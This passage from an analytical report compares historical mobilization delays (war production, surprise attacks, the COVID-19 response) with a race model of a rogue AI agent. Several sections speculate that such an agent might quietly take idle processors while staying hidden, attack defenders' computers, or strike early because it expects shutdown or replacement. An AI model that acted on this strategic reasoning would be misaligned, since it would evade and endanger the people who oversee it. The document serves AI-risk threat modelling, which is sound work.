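New factories need machine tools, which other factories have to make first. American machine-tool output rose roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942 and then began to fall, well before aircraft production peaked. At Mesquite, the Army and its contractor tried to skip this step, and the finished plant could not make the product.

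Suppliers cause delay because a shell needs all its parts, and separate plants make the steel body, explosive filling, fuze, primer and propellant. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, partly because of a new plant in Kansas with a capacity of 12,000 a month (Chambers, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*, 2026). That capacity would be of little use without enough steel bodies, which the inspectors identified as the limiting factor (Military Times, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*, 2026).

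A missile part can be produced much faster than a whole missile. In September 2026 Lockheed Martin received its first housing components for the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, 22 days after signing a contract with a General Motors subsidiary. The carmaker already had the casting and machining equipment. Military Times' *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (2026) also cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the whole interceptor takes about 42 months to produce. Getting one component sooner shortens that time only if that component was holding up the rest.

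Training takes time even when weapons are plentiful. The American armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 9 million in 1943, and every new aircraft needed a trained crew and mechanics. Factories could also have used the recruits and their instructors as workers.

The US government took a long time to find a system for allocating scarce materials that worked. In 1941 and 1942 it gave urgent orders priority ratings, but so many orders were rated highly that a high rating no longer guaranteed steel or aluminium. In November 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, announced a replacement that allocated fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. The new system took full effect only in mid-1943, a year and a half after Pearl Harbor.

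Better administration would not have removed all these delays. Harrison argues that detailed controls mattered less than an economy's ability to hold together under stress, and he points to the Soviet Union, which mobilized further than Britain despite what he calls "administrative shambles". The Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its output from civilian to military use between 1940 and 1942, the largest two-year shift among the six powers. Britain's largest shift was 38 per cent, America's 31 or 32 and Germany's 29. So even a country that was fighting for survival and had begun to mobilize before it was invaded took two years to redirect less than half of its output.

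### What factories cannot show about software and computing

Each bomber takes a great deal of metal and labour, and a factory has to produce many before they make much difference. But once engineers have a good repair for a software flaw, they can copy it with almost no labour or materials, so the delay depends on how long they take to find it and how long owners take to install it. A data centre can also switch to a different program without new machine tools. Production figures for shells and aircraft don't measure how long these steps take, or how much AI systems could speed up the engineering.

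The wartime record is a better guide if the response requires new hardware. Additional chips, data centres and power connections need sites, specialized machines and long chains of suppliers, much as aircraft did. Political consent and priority rules could matter even if the response uses only existing hardware, because someone has to decide whose computing jobs to interrupt. American factories in both wars were almost entirely beyond the enemy's reach, but a rogue agent might attack the computers that defenders needed for their response. In that case, the American record would understate how long mobilization takes.

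### Time from decision to output

The table counts months from the event named in each row. "First useful output" means the first significant addition that the armed forces could use or, for the army of 1918, its first attack by a whole division. If a response took as long as Willow Run took to produce its first bomber, an agent with ten doublings left would complete them before the response arrived if its doubling time were under about 52 days.

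| Case and starting point | First useful output | Peak output |
|---|---|---|
| American rifles, from the declaration of war in April 1917 | 4 months | War ended after 19 months |
| American army in France, from the same date | 14 months | 18 months, when its largest offensive began |
| American military aircraft, from Roosevelt's call in May 1940 | About 12 months to triple output | 46 months |
| American military aircraft, from Pearl Harbor | Already in large-scale production | 27 months |
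| Willow Run, from groundbreaking in April 1941 | 17 months | 36 months |
| American 155 mm shells, from the invasion of February 2022 | About 20 months to double output | Goal not reached after 53 months |
| Mesquite shell plant, from the order of November 2022 | None after 40 months | Not reached |

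## Have attackers won by acting before a stronger opponent mobilized?

If a country needs a year or more to turn its industry to war, a weaker enemy may hope to win before it has done so. Germany tried this against Britain in 1917 and against France in 1940, and Japan tried it against the United States in 1941. Only the attack on France succeeded, and four years later Germany lost what it had gained. Smaller seizures have worked more often, largely because the victims chose not to go to war over them.

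### Germany's submarine campaign, 1917

By late 1916, German leaders had argued for nearly two years about whether submarines should sink all merchant ships bound for Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Doing so would probably bring the United States into the war. In a memorandum of 22 December, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the naval staff, argued that Germany should accept that risk because Britain would have to ask for peace within five months.

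Holtzendorff started with about 20 million tons of British merchant shipping. The armed forces had requisitioned 8.6 million tons, Britain's allies were using 2 million, and repairs and coastal trade took up another 1.5 million. That left at most 8 million tons to supply Britain, or only 6.75 million judging by port statistics. He added 0.9 million tons of Allied ships and about 3 million tons of neutral ones, and put the total serving Britain at 10.75 million.

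He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and to frighten away two fifths of the neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would lose 4.2 million of its 10.75 million tons, or 39 per cent. (Another English translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, has traffic falling *to* 39 per cent, but that doesn't fit his numbers.) Germany's existing restricted campaign would remove only about 18 per cent in the same time, a loss he thought Britain could bear.

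The plan also depended on the harvest. Crops had failed in much of the world in 1916, and Holtzendorff believed that North America would have almost no wheat to spare from February. Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. To finish before the next harvest, the campaign had to start by 1 February and succeed by 1 August.

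Holtzendorff planned on the assumption that the United States would enter the war, and he relied on it being slow to mobilize. American troops needed ships to cross the Atlantic, and money could not substitute for ships. He had arranged for most of the German merchant ships sheltering in American ports since 1914 to be damaged before the Americans could use them. According to the John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader* (2026), many German leaders thought American entry was irrelevant because Germany would win within months. They approved the submarine campaign on 9 January 1917.

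Britain was still fighting in August 1917, although Holtzendorff was right about the sinkings and about how slowly American troops would arrive. The historian Holger Herwig writes in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month in the first four months and 506,000 in the next two. Only 225,000 American soldiers had landed in France by the end of 1917.

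In the race model, Holtzendorff estimated his own speed well but set K, the point at which Britain would have to give up, far too low. He had treated British needs as fixed and ignored most of the world's shipping, some of which Britain could requisition. The British government gave grain priority over other cargoes, and four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed. Bakers mixed other flours into bread, which saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat flour. County officials had farmers plough up about a million acres of grassland in 1917 and a similar area in 1918. Builders put off new houses so that coal mines could have the timber.

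Holtzendorff had considered rationing and concluded that Britain lacked the officials and the public discipline for it. Bankers, economists and grain merchants had helped him collect his figures, but shipping registers don't record what Knorr would later call administrative competence, and Holtzendorff misjudged Britain's.

Convoys, groups of merchant ships that sail together under naval escort, also kept supplies moving. Holtzendorff had dismissed them because they would move at the pace of the slowest ship, crowd the ports and offer submarines an easy target. Herwig reports that only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost, about 0.4 per cent. Convoys were not fully working until the summer of 1917, some five months after the campaign began. Most of that delay came from deciding whether to use them, since they mainly reorganized ships that already existed.

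People at the time thought Germany was close to winning. In April, when losses peaked at more than 850,000 tons, the head of the Royal Navy told an American admiral that the Germans would win unless Britain stopped the losses soon. Herwig thinks the danger was smaller, noting that British working-class families ate as much bread, flour, beef and milk in 1917–18 as before the war. If losses had stayed at the April level, Britain might have run out of ways to adjust, but his evidence suggests it was still a long way from that point.

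Germany had also failed to mobilize for its own attack. A naval study in 1914 had estimated that a campaign around Britain would need at least 222 submarines. Germany began the campaign with 111 submarines, and repairs and travel left an average of 32 on patrol during 1917. None of the submarines it ordered from May 1916 onwards entered service in time to fight.

The campaign also brought the United States into the war, the country whose help Britain most needed. By 1917, Herwig writes, Britain's ability to keep borrowing depended almost entirely on American credit. German crews damaged their ships in American ports, but American yards repaired them. Eighteen of those ships then carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France.

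### Japan, 1941

The American oil embargo of summer 1941 left Japan with enough oil for perhaps two years. Its leaders planned to cripple the American Pacific Fleet, seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and fortify a ring of islands. They hoped that the United States would then accept a settlement rather than fight to retake everything. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would happen after that.

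To win the war it began in 1941, Japan didn't have to outproduce the United States, but it had to make the Americans lose interest before their industry took effect. Bookshare's *Japan's Decision For War In 1941*, a synopsis of a study by the strategist Jeffrey Record, puts American industry at ten times the size of Japan's. In Record's view, Japan's leaders underestimated how resolute American society would be once aroused and overestimated how far fighting spirit could make up for inferior resources.

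Yamamoto's estimate was accurate. Japan had conquered most of what it wanted by May 1942, and lost four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway in June, six months after Pearl Harbor. All three American carriers at Midway were in service before the war, so the United States stopped Japan's expansion with forces it already had. It used the ships and aircraft it mobilized later to push Japan back.

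Japan had time to act before the United States mobilized and used it well, but nothing it captured kept the Americans from returning. The attack on Pearl Harbor missed the carriers, the fuel tanks and the repair yards, and the factories on the American mainland were out of reach. The captured oil helped less than Japan had expected because American submarines sank tankers carrying it home.

### France, 1940

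Britain and France expected and prepared for a long war. In 1938 their combined economies, excluding their empires, were roughly a quarter larger than those of Germany and Austria. They planned to blockade Germany, build up their forces and attack in 1941 or later. Hitler also thought time favoured the Allies, which was one of his reasons for attacking early. Many of his generals were doubtful, and the German command had no firm timetable for defeating France.

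Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940. Its armoured divisions came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French had few good troops, and reached the Channel ten days later. This cut off the best Allied armies, which were in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the attack.

France is the clearest case of economic superiority that never took effect, but it is a poor example of an attacker catching an unmobilized enemy. France had called up its army eight months earlier, and the Allies had more tanks than the Germans, who won by using their mobilized forces better. The result mattered so much because the battlefield was next to France's factories. Once Germany occupied the industrial north, France could no longer produce the aircraft and guns it had planned for 1941.

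Britain could still mobilize behind the Channel, and the armies that landed in Normandy in June 1944 depended heavily on American industry. The French government that fell in 1940 never regained power, but Germany's gain lasted only four years.

### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, took the country in about two days and announced its annexation on 8 August. Saddam Hussein seems to have expected the United States to accept the result. According to the Iraqi transcript, he told the American ambassador a week before the invasion that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

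The first American paratroopers reached Saudi Arabia within about a week, but they had few heavy weapons and could not have stopped an Iraqi armoured attack. The coalition's air campaign began only on 17 January, 168 days after the invasion, and its ground forces freed Kuwait at the end of February. Moving more than half a million people and their equipment took most of the time, since the United States already had its Cold War forces and did not have to build new factories or train a new army.

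Iraq stopped at the Saudi border and left the coalition the ports and airfields it needed. If Iraqi forces had captured them in August, the build-up would have been much harder. Even so, recovering Kuwait did not undo all the harm. People had died, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they withdrew.

### Israel, 1973

Reservists made up most of Israel's wartime army, so the small regular force had to hold until they arrived. Israeli plans relied on about 48 hours' warning. The government received a definite warning about ten hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones.

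The first reserve tank units reached the Golan within about a day, just as Syrian forces threatened to break through. By 10 October Israel had pushed the Syrians back to the pre-war line. This mobilization was much faster than any of the others because Israel had in effect completed most of the redirection stage in peacetime, by training the reservists and keeping their tanks in depots, and because the distances were short.

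Egypt had a smaller aim than Syria. President Anwar Sadat wanted to take a strip of land across the Suez Canal and hold it until the United States and the Soviet Union pressed for negotiations. His army crossed the canal within hours and still held most of that strip at the ceasefire, although by then Israeli forces had crossed in the other direction and surrounded part of his army. Under a later treaty, Egypt had recovered the whole Sinai peninsula by 1982. Sadat did not win before Israel mobilized, but his limited attack gained him what a long war probably would not have.

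### Small seizures

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) defines a fait accompli as imposing a limited gain without permission, in the hope that the opponent will relent rather than escalate. In Altman's analogy, an armed robber uses brute force if he shoots a man and takes his wallet, coercion if he threatens the man until he hands it over, and a fait accompli if he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back. Altman classes Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli and Iraq's conquest of Kuwait as brute force.

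An attacker who tries a fait accompli relies on the decision stage of the mobilization lag. If the victim never decides to fight, how fast it could have moved its forces doesn't matter.

States have often made this bet. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) gives his figures since 1945 as 82 land grabs and two gains by coercion. His 2018 presentation lists 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

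Attackers have also become more careful about what they take. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman finds that before 1945 they often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war, and they increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. These seizures can still lead to war. Altman's latest book, *Taking Territory*, uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945.

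These counts don't measure how often the gains lasted, because an attacker can seize land without a war and lose it later. Argentina held the Falklands for 74 days before a British task force took them back. In 1999, Pakistan gave up the heights it had occupied at Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir, within about three months. Russia had held Crimea for eight years when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The island figures support the narrower conclusion that victims of small seizures have rarely gone to war over them.

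### What decided the outcome

Attackers did best when they could reach the resources their opponents would otherwise have mobilized. Germany captured much of France's industry, but neither Germany nor Japan could reach America's. Iraq took every factory and oil well in Kuwait, but other countries used their own resources to defeat it. A small victim's chances therefore depend on whether its allies' resources are out of the attacker's reach and whether the allies are willing to use them.

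Several attackers also misjudged how the attack would affect that willingness. Holtzendorff and the Japanese leaders hoped to exhaust or frighten their enemies, but their attacks gave the American government the public support for war that it had lacked. Small seizures avoid this reaction by staying below what Knorr described as the level of severe provocation. France lost the will to fight before it ran out of resources. Some ministers wanted to continue the war from North Africa with the fleet and the empire, but the government asked for an armistice.

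Most of the gains in these cases were reversible. An army can retake land and shipyards can replace ships, so a stronger country that kept its productive base and its will to fight could recover its losses months or years later.

Five famous cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Historians write far more about world wars than about an uninhabited island that changed hands without fighting. Altman's more complete data showed that attempts to take parts of countries had been far more common since 1945 than earlier researchers had recognized. A list of famous failures therefore makes early action look less promising than it is.

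Leaders' reasons for attacking bias the historical sample in both directions. Leaders who expect to lose usually don't attack, so the attackers on record should have had better chances than average. But Germany in 1917 and Japan in 1941 attacked because they thought waiting would be worse, and desperate governments accept poor odds. An AI agent that could safely wait would not need to take such a gamble, but one that expected its developer to shut it down or replace it might be in much the same position as Japan.

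### Which conditions carry over to an AI agent

Distance would protect defenders much less against an AI agent, because it would use the same networks and the same kinds of data centre as they do. But the agent would also depend on this infrastructure. Germany did not need the British ships it sank, whereas an agent that disabled power stations and chip factories would cut off its own supplies unless it had already secured replacements. The agent would therefore have a reason to leave much of the defenders' productive base intact, at least at first.

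An open attack would probably unite people against the agent, so a careful agent would have reason to act more like the states in Altman's data and take things that nobody was guarding, such as idle processors. It might do even better than those states while it stayed hidden, because a government that loses an island knows who took it and has to decide to let the matter go, whereas a company can't respond to a theft it hasn't noticed. Once people found the agent, they would probably tolerate it less than a government tolerates the loss of an island, because the agent could keep growing.

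The agent in the race model keeps doubling, which none of these attackers did. Germany's submarine fleet hardly grew and sank roughly the same tonnage each month, which gave Britain time to organize convoys. If an agent had ten doublings left, a response that took about 150 days, as the convoys did, would arrive too late if the agent doubled in less than 15 days. A response that took about one day, as Israel's first reservists did, would arrive too late only if the agent doubled in less than 2.4 hours.

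An agent would also have trouble estimating K, because nobody has yet seen how societies would adapt to an attack by a rogue AI system. Holtzendorff had good data on British shipping and still could not predict how Britain would adapt. A wrong estimate might also lead an agent to act too early, which would be better for humanity than a well-timed attack but could still kill people.

Most of the historical attackers needed their opponent to agree to terms, which is another weakness an agent might not share. Holtzendorff needed Britain to ask for peace, and Japan needed the United States to accept a settlement. Britain could lose as many ships as he had predicted and still deny him victory by fighting on. An agent that wanted people dead, or wanted only to keep its copies running, would not need anyone's agreement, so refusing to surrender would not be enough to defeat it.

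## How long did the response to COVID-19 take, and what did the delay cost?

The COVID-19 pandemic was closer to the race model than any of these wars, because a virus can spread without anyone surrendering, and infections keep doubling until people stop it or it runs short of new hosts. In early 2020, infections doubled about every three days in many places, a rate that multiplies them a thousandfold in a month. The countries it reached had far greater resources than the virus, but nearly all of these were latent.

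The pandemic did irreversible harm gradually, with more deaths for each day of delay, rather than in a single step. Defenders could also fall too far behind to catch up in one part of the response, as Britain did with contact tracing. Government advisers recorded on 18 February that the public health agency could handle about five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 if it expanded. By 12 March the government had stopped trying to trace the contacts of every case.

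The table counts from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus's genome became public.

| Response | First available | Available on a large scale | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American diagnostic test | 24 days | About 8 weeks | Replacing a faulty test |
| Ventilators from American carmakers | About 14 weeks | About 33 weeks | Manufacture |
| N95 masks in the United States | At once, from a small stockpile | About a year | Expanding production |
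| Dexamethasone, a drug tested in Britain | 157 days | Almost immediately | The trial |
| mRNA vaccines | 332 days | About 15 months, for half of American adults | Trials, then worldwide supply |

### Diagnostic tests in the United States

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually makes the first American test for a new disease and sends it to public health laboratories. The CDC sent its complete application for a COVID-19 test to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, on 3 February. The FDA authorized the test the next day.

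By 10 February, ten laboratories had reported that one component of the CDC's test didn't work, and two days later the number was 26. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing patients, because it dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that used the tests. On 21 February it learned from the CDC that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The FDA had authorized no other test, and many laboratories didn't know they could apply for authorization.

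On 26 February the FDA let laboratories leave out the faulty component. Three days later it let qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them. Contractors were by then making the CDC's test and released more than a million tests in the first week of March. But swabs and chemicals soon ran short, and testing remained limited throughout the United States until the end of April, according to *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*.

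Designing the test took little more than three weeks, and reviewing it took a day. Getting a working version to laboratories took another month, long enough for the epidemic to double about ten times.

The cause of the test kit failure is a small example of latent resources that nobody could mobilize in time. The CDC laboratory in charge had two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the CDC's much larger influenza division, which makes a new test every year. About 13 came, some part-time. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that, according to staff, other parts of the agency were trying to keep their own teams together.

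The laboratory also needed synthetic viral material to check its test. Outside manufacturers said they couldn't interrupt their existing orders for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made the material while it was also making the test's ingredients. It normally avoided making both at the same time because one could contaminate the other. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused the test's failure. The CDC could not determine from its own analysis whether the cause was contamination or some other error in the process.

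South Korea authorized a company's test on 4 February, the same day as the FDA. Its officials had met manufacturers a week earlier and could use an emergency procedure created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. By the end of February, South Korean laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day.

The FDA's later haste also caused problems. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infections, without authorization. By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy, and some worked so badly that the FDA had to take further action.

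### Masks, ventilators and the Defense Production Act

Supercomputer owners could lend their machines to COVID-19 researchers within weeks, but mask production took longer to expand because factories needed special machinery and filter material. Until production grew, American hospitals depended on imports and a national stockpile. The masks distributed from that stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic had never been fully replaced. The health department distributed most of the stockpile's protective equipment within a month.

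The government's main legal tool for speeding up production was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and later extended to other emergencies. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020), a report by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, sets out the powers that were in force that year:

- Under Title I, the government can require a company to fill its order before those of other customers. It can also order companies to reserve capacity, to divert materials or facilities from one purpose to another, or to limit how much of something they use for a given purpose.
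- Under Title III, it can offer loans, purchases and promises to buy, so that companies can afford to expand production.
- Title VII protects companies from lawsuits by the customers they made wait. It also gives limited protection from antitrust law to companies that cooperate under voluntary agreements.

The Defense Production Act settles in advance whose orders have to wait, a question that would otherwise take up much of the decision stage, but someone still has to invoke it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, President Trump signed the first order delegating its powers for the pandemic on 18 March. That was eight weeks after the first confirmed American case. Once officials had set up a procedure, decisions could be very quick. In urgent cases, the White House task force had one hour to object. But the health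 department had little experience with the act, and GAO found that the department had to set up new offices to manage the work.

By the end of September 2020, federal agencies had placed priority ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.3 billion. Nine of these contracts were for roughly 181,000 ventilators. Two partnerships between ventilator makers and the carmakers Ford and General Motors, whose factories had closed because of the pandemic, were to supply nearly 80,000 of them. General Motors and its partner delivered their first ventilators in mid-April, about four weeks after announcing their partnership. Unlike in 1941, the carmakers had idle workers. They were also making a product that someone else had already designed.

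Even so, most of the ventilators arrived after the first peak in American deaths, in April, and the health department cut two of its orders because demand had fallen. It's also unclear how much of the increase was due to the act. General Motors was already working on ventilators when Trump ordered it to make them, and GAO noted that the federal contracts database had no field to identify the pandemic contracts that used the act's powers.

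Masks took longer. Two agencies put priority ratings on orders for about 889 million N95 and similar masks, which filter out fine particles. One of them, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had received 166.5 million by 10 September. The other, the health department, gave GAO no delivery figures. In September, FEMA still had unfilled requests from state and local governments for 2.7 million medical N95s and 149 million nitrile gloves. It did not expect the supply of N95s to meet demand until January 2021.

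A priority rating can get a hospital's order filled sooner, but the overall backlog shrinks only when factories make more, and new capacity took the longest to add. The Defense Department had awarded $637 million for 18 projects to expand production, all at companies that already made these supplies in the United States. Six were due to finish by the end of 2020 and the other twelve between January and November 2021.

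### The RECOVERY trial

In March 2020 doctors knew of no drug that would keep COVID-19 patients alive. Two Oxford researchers, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, drafted a plan for a trial called RECOVERY on about 10 March, and a British hospital enrolled the first patient on 19 March. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several existing drugs.

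One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked. In a comparison of 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who didn't, it reduced deaths by about a third in those on ventilators and by about a fifth in those receiving only oxygen. The researchers announced this on 16 June, and the National Health Service (NHS) approved the treatment for its hospitals the same day.

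The trial itself took up 89 of the 98 days from plan to result, so there was little time to save before or after it. The researchers needed thousands of patients, because a smaller trial could easily have missed an effect of this size, and they judged each treatment by how many patients died within 28 days. British deaths had peaked in early April, before the result, so most of the patients who benefited fell ill in later waves.

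Britain could start a trial of this size in nine days because it had a single health service and a network of research nurses that the government had funded since 2006. More than 175 hospitals took part and had enrolled over 11,500 patients by June. The organizers kept paperwork to a minimum so that overworked staff could take part. In most countries, researchers ran many small trials instead. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, later reviewed nearly 3,000 treatment groups in COVID-19 trials around the world. They found that only about 5 per cent belonged to trials that were randomized and large enough to give a clear answer. Doctors and patients were willing to take part in trials, but most of their effort did not show which drugs worked.

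Acting without such a trial was faster but sometimes led to wrong decisions. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 patients on 28 March. It withdrew the authorization on 15 June, ten days after RECOVERY reported that the drug did not reduce deaths.

### The first mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making one of a virus's proteins, which the immune system then learns to recognize. To target a different virus, a manufacturer mainly has to change the instructions. The American company Moderna and scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a design for a COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome became public.

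Moderna finished the first batch on 7 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, day 65. The last stage of testing began on 27 July with about 30,000 volunteers. Moderna announced the first results from that stage on 16 November, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on 18 December, day 342. Human testing and review took 277 days, about four fifths of the 342 days.

Much of that time was unavoidable under the rules for such trials. After small trials to find a safe dose, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease in their daily lives. The vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech entered its last stage of testing on the same day as Moderna's. When Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November, only 94 of more than 43,000 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19. The FDA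 also wanted safety data on half of the participants for at least two months after their second dose.

Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* dates the first authorized American vaccination to 14 December. The country's count of COVID-19 deaths passed 300,000 that day.

Governments had shortened the next stage by paying companies to make vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Even so, for most of the world, supply took longer than the trials had. Half of American adults had received at least one dose by mid-April 2021, four months after authorization. Half of the world's population had not received one until early November, when the share in low-income countries was still below one in twenty.

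The two-day vaccine design depended on decades of earlier work. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania described a chemical change to mRNA that keeps the immune system from attacking it. By 2017, scientists studying MERS had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. Moderna and the NIH had worked together on a MERS vaccine and were planning to rehearse a rapid response with another virus in 2020. If the new virus had belonged to a family that nobody had studied, the design stage could have taken far longer.

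### What a week of delay cost

Medical products came too late for the first wave, so the only way to slow it was to reduce contact between people. That required almost no new equipment and could begin as soon as governments and the public were willing.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated what would have happened if Americans had responded in the same way but earlier. They modeled the country as counties linked by travel, and fitted the model to reported infections and deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each county from 15 March to 3 May. Transmission fell sharply as people stayed at home. Pei and colleagues then reran the simulated epidemic with that fall moved to an earlier date.

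The first version of the study, from May 2020, found that acting a week earlier would have prevented 62 per cent of reported infections (95 per cent interval 55 to 68) and 55 per cent of reported deaths (46 to 62). The United States had reported about 65,000 deaths by 3 May, so acting a week earlier would have saved some 36,000 people up to that date. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83 per cent of the deaths. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) also gives the 62 and 55 per cent figures, but for action "1-2 weeks earlier".

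In November 2025, a British public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett published its findings on the government's decisions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. Modelling indicated that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48 per cent (Firstpost quotes the percentage). A model from Imperial College London had produced the same estimate, with 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600 and a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

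Other studies give figures of the same order:

- *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that England would have had about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if it had acted a week earlier. The lockdown could also have been half as long, 35 days instead of 69. This estimate is probably higher than the Inquiry's in part because it also moves the voluntary measures of mid-March.
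- *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19* put the reduction from an earlier lockdown in Italy at about 12,800 deaths, or 44 per cent.
- One model in the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* gives 40,991 cases if measures had begun five days earlier and 351,874 if they had begun five days later. That is about three doublings in ten days.

These studies share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All of them assume that people would have reduced their contacts just as much at an earlier date, when far fewer had died. Fear of the disease was one reason people stayed at home, and fear grew with the number of deaths. The intervals around the estimates don't account for this uncertainty. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the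 first version of Pei and colleagues' study, adds that the study lumps all the measures together and applies mainly to densely populated cities.

An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the Inquiry's estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent on average. But a study of the effect of legal orders can give a low figure because people were already staying at home without them. The American model estimates what would have happened if the whole change in behaviour, voluntary or not, had begun sooner, so it is better evidence for the value of early action than for that of any particular law.

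Not all studies of timing find a steady effect. In *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, each day of delay lengthened the time to the peak by only about a day, but regions that acted late did much worse. The effect may depend on acting before some threshold.

An early lockdown may also only postpone infections, which the models would not show because they end in early summer. Postponement still helped a great deal in 2020, because a patient who fell seriously ill in July instead of April could receive dexamethasone, and many people who avoided the virus until 2021 were vaccinated before they were exposed to it.

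The Inquiry's account suggests that slow detection and slow decisions each caused part of the delay. Ministers didn't know how widely the virus had spread because there were too few tests, and Hallett called February a "lost month". By the autumn they had far better information but were slow again. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it didn't begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. All four British governments acted in time only in 2021, when the Delta variant arrived and they delayed reopening to let vaccination catch up.

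### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 Britain used its presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, to propose that the world should be able to have a vaccine authorized and ready for mass production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Delivery to most people would still come later. The plan, called the 100 Days Mission, also covers tests and treatments.

Moderna's vaccine took 65 days to reach its first volunteer. On the same schedule, a 100-day target would leave 35 days for all human trials and the regulator's decision, which together took 277 days in 2020. The plan therefore relies on doing much of the testing beforehand. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses and test them in people, so that regulators could judge the final version largely from the immune response it produces. Using AI to speed up vaccine design would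 save little time, because the design took only two days in 2020.

The latest progress report, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026), concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Research spending on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and in 2025 the United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut their funding for international health and research. The United States closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of NIH centres that searched for antiviral drugs. Vaccines are the best funded of the three products, and few new treatments have reached even mid-stage trials.

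There has been some progress. Countries adopted a World Health Organization (WHO) agreement on pandemics in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating its rules for sharing samples of new pathogens. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet a high WHO standard. A new coalition to develop antiviral drugs was due to begin work in 2026 with limited funding.

The Secretariat also warns that the systems for starting a rapid response have had too little testing. Its mandate ends in March 2027, and it has not yet decided who will monitor progress after that.

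Even complete success would have left a gap in 2020, because the hundredth day after the genome's publication was 20 April. By then, more than 40,000 Americans had died and no factory had made doses for the public.

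## How quickly can computing power, money and expertise be redirected?

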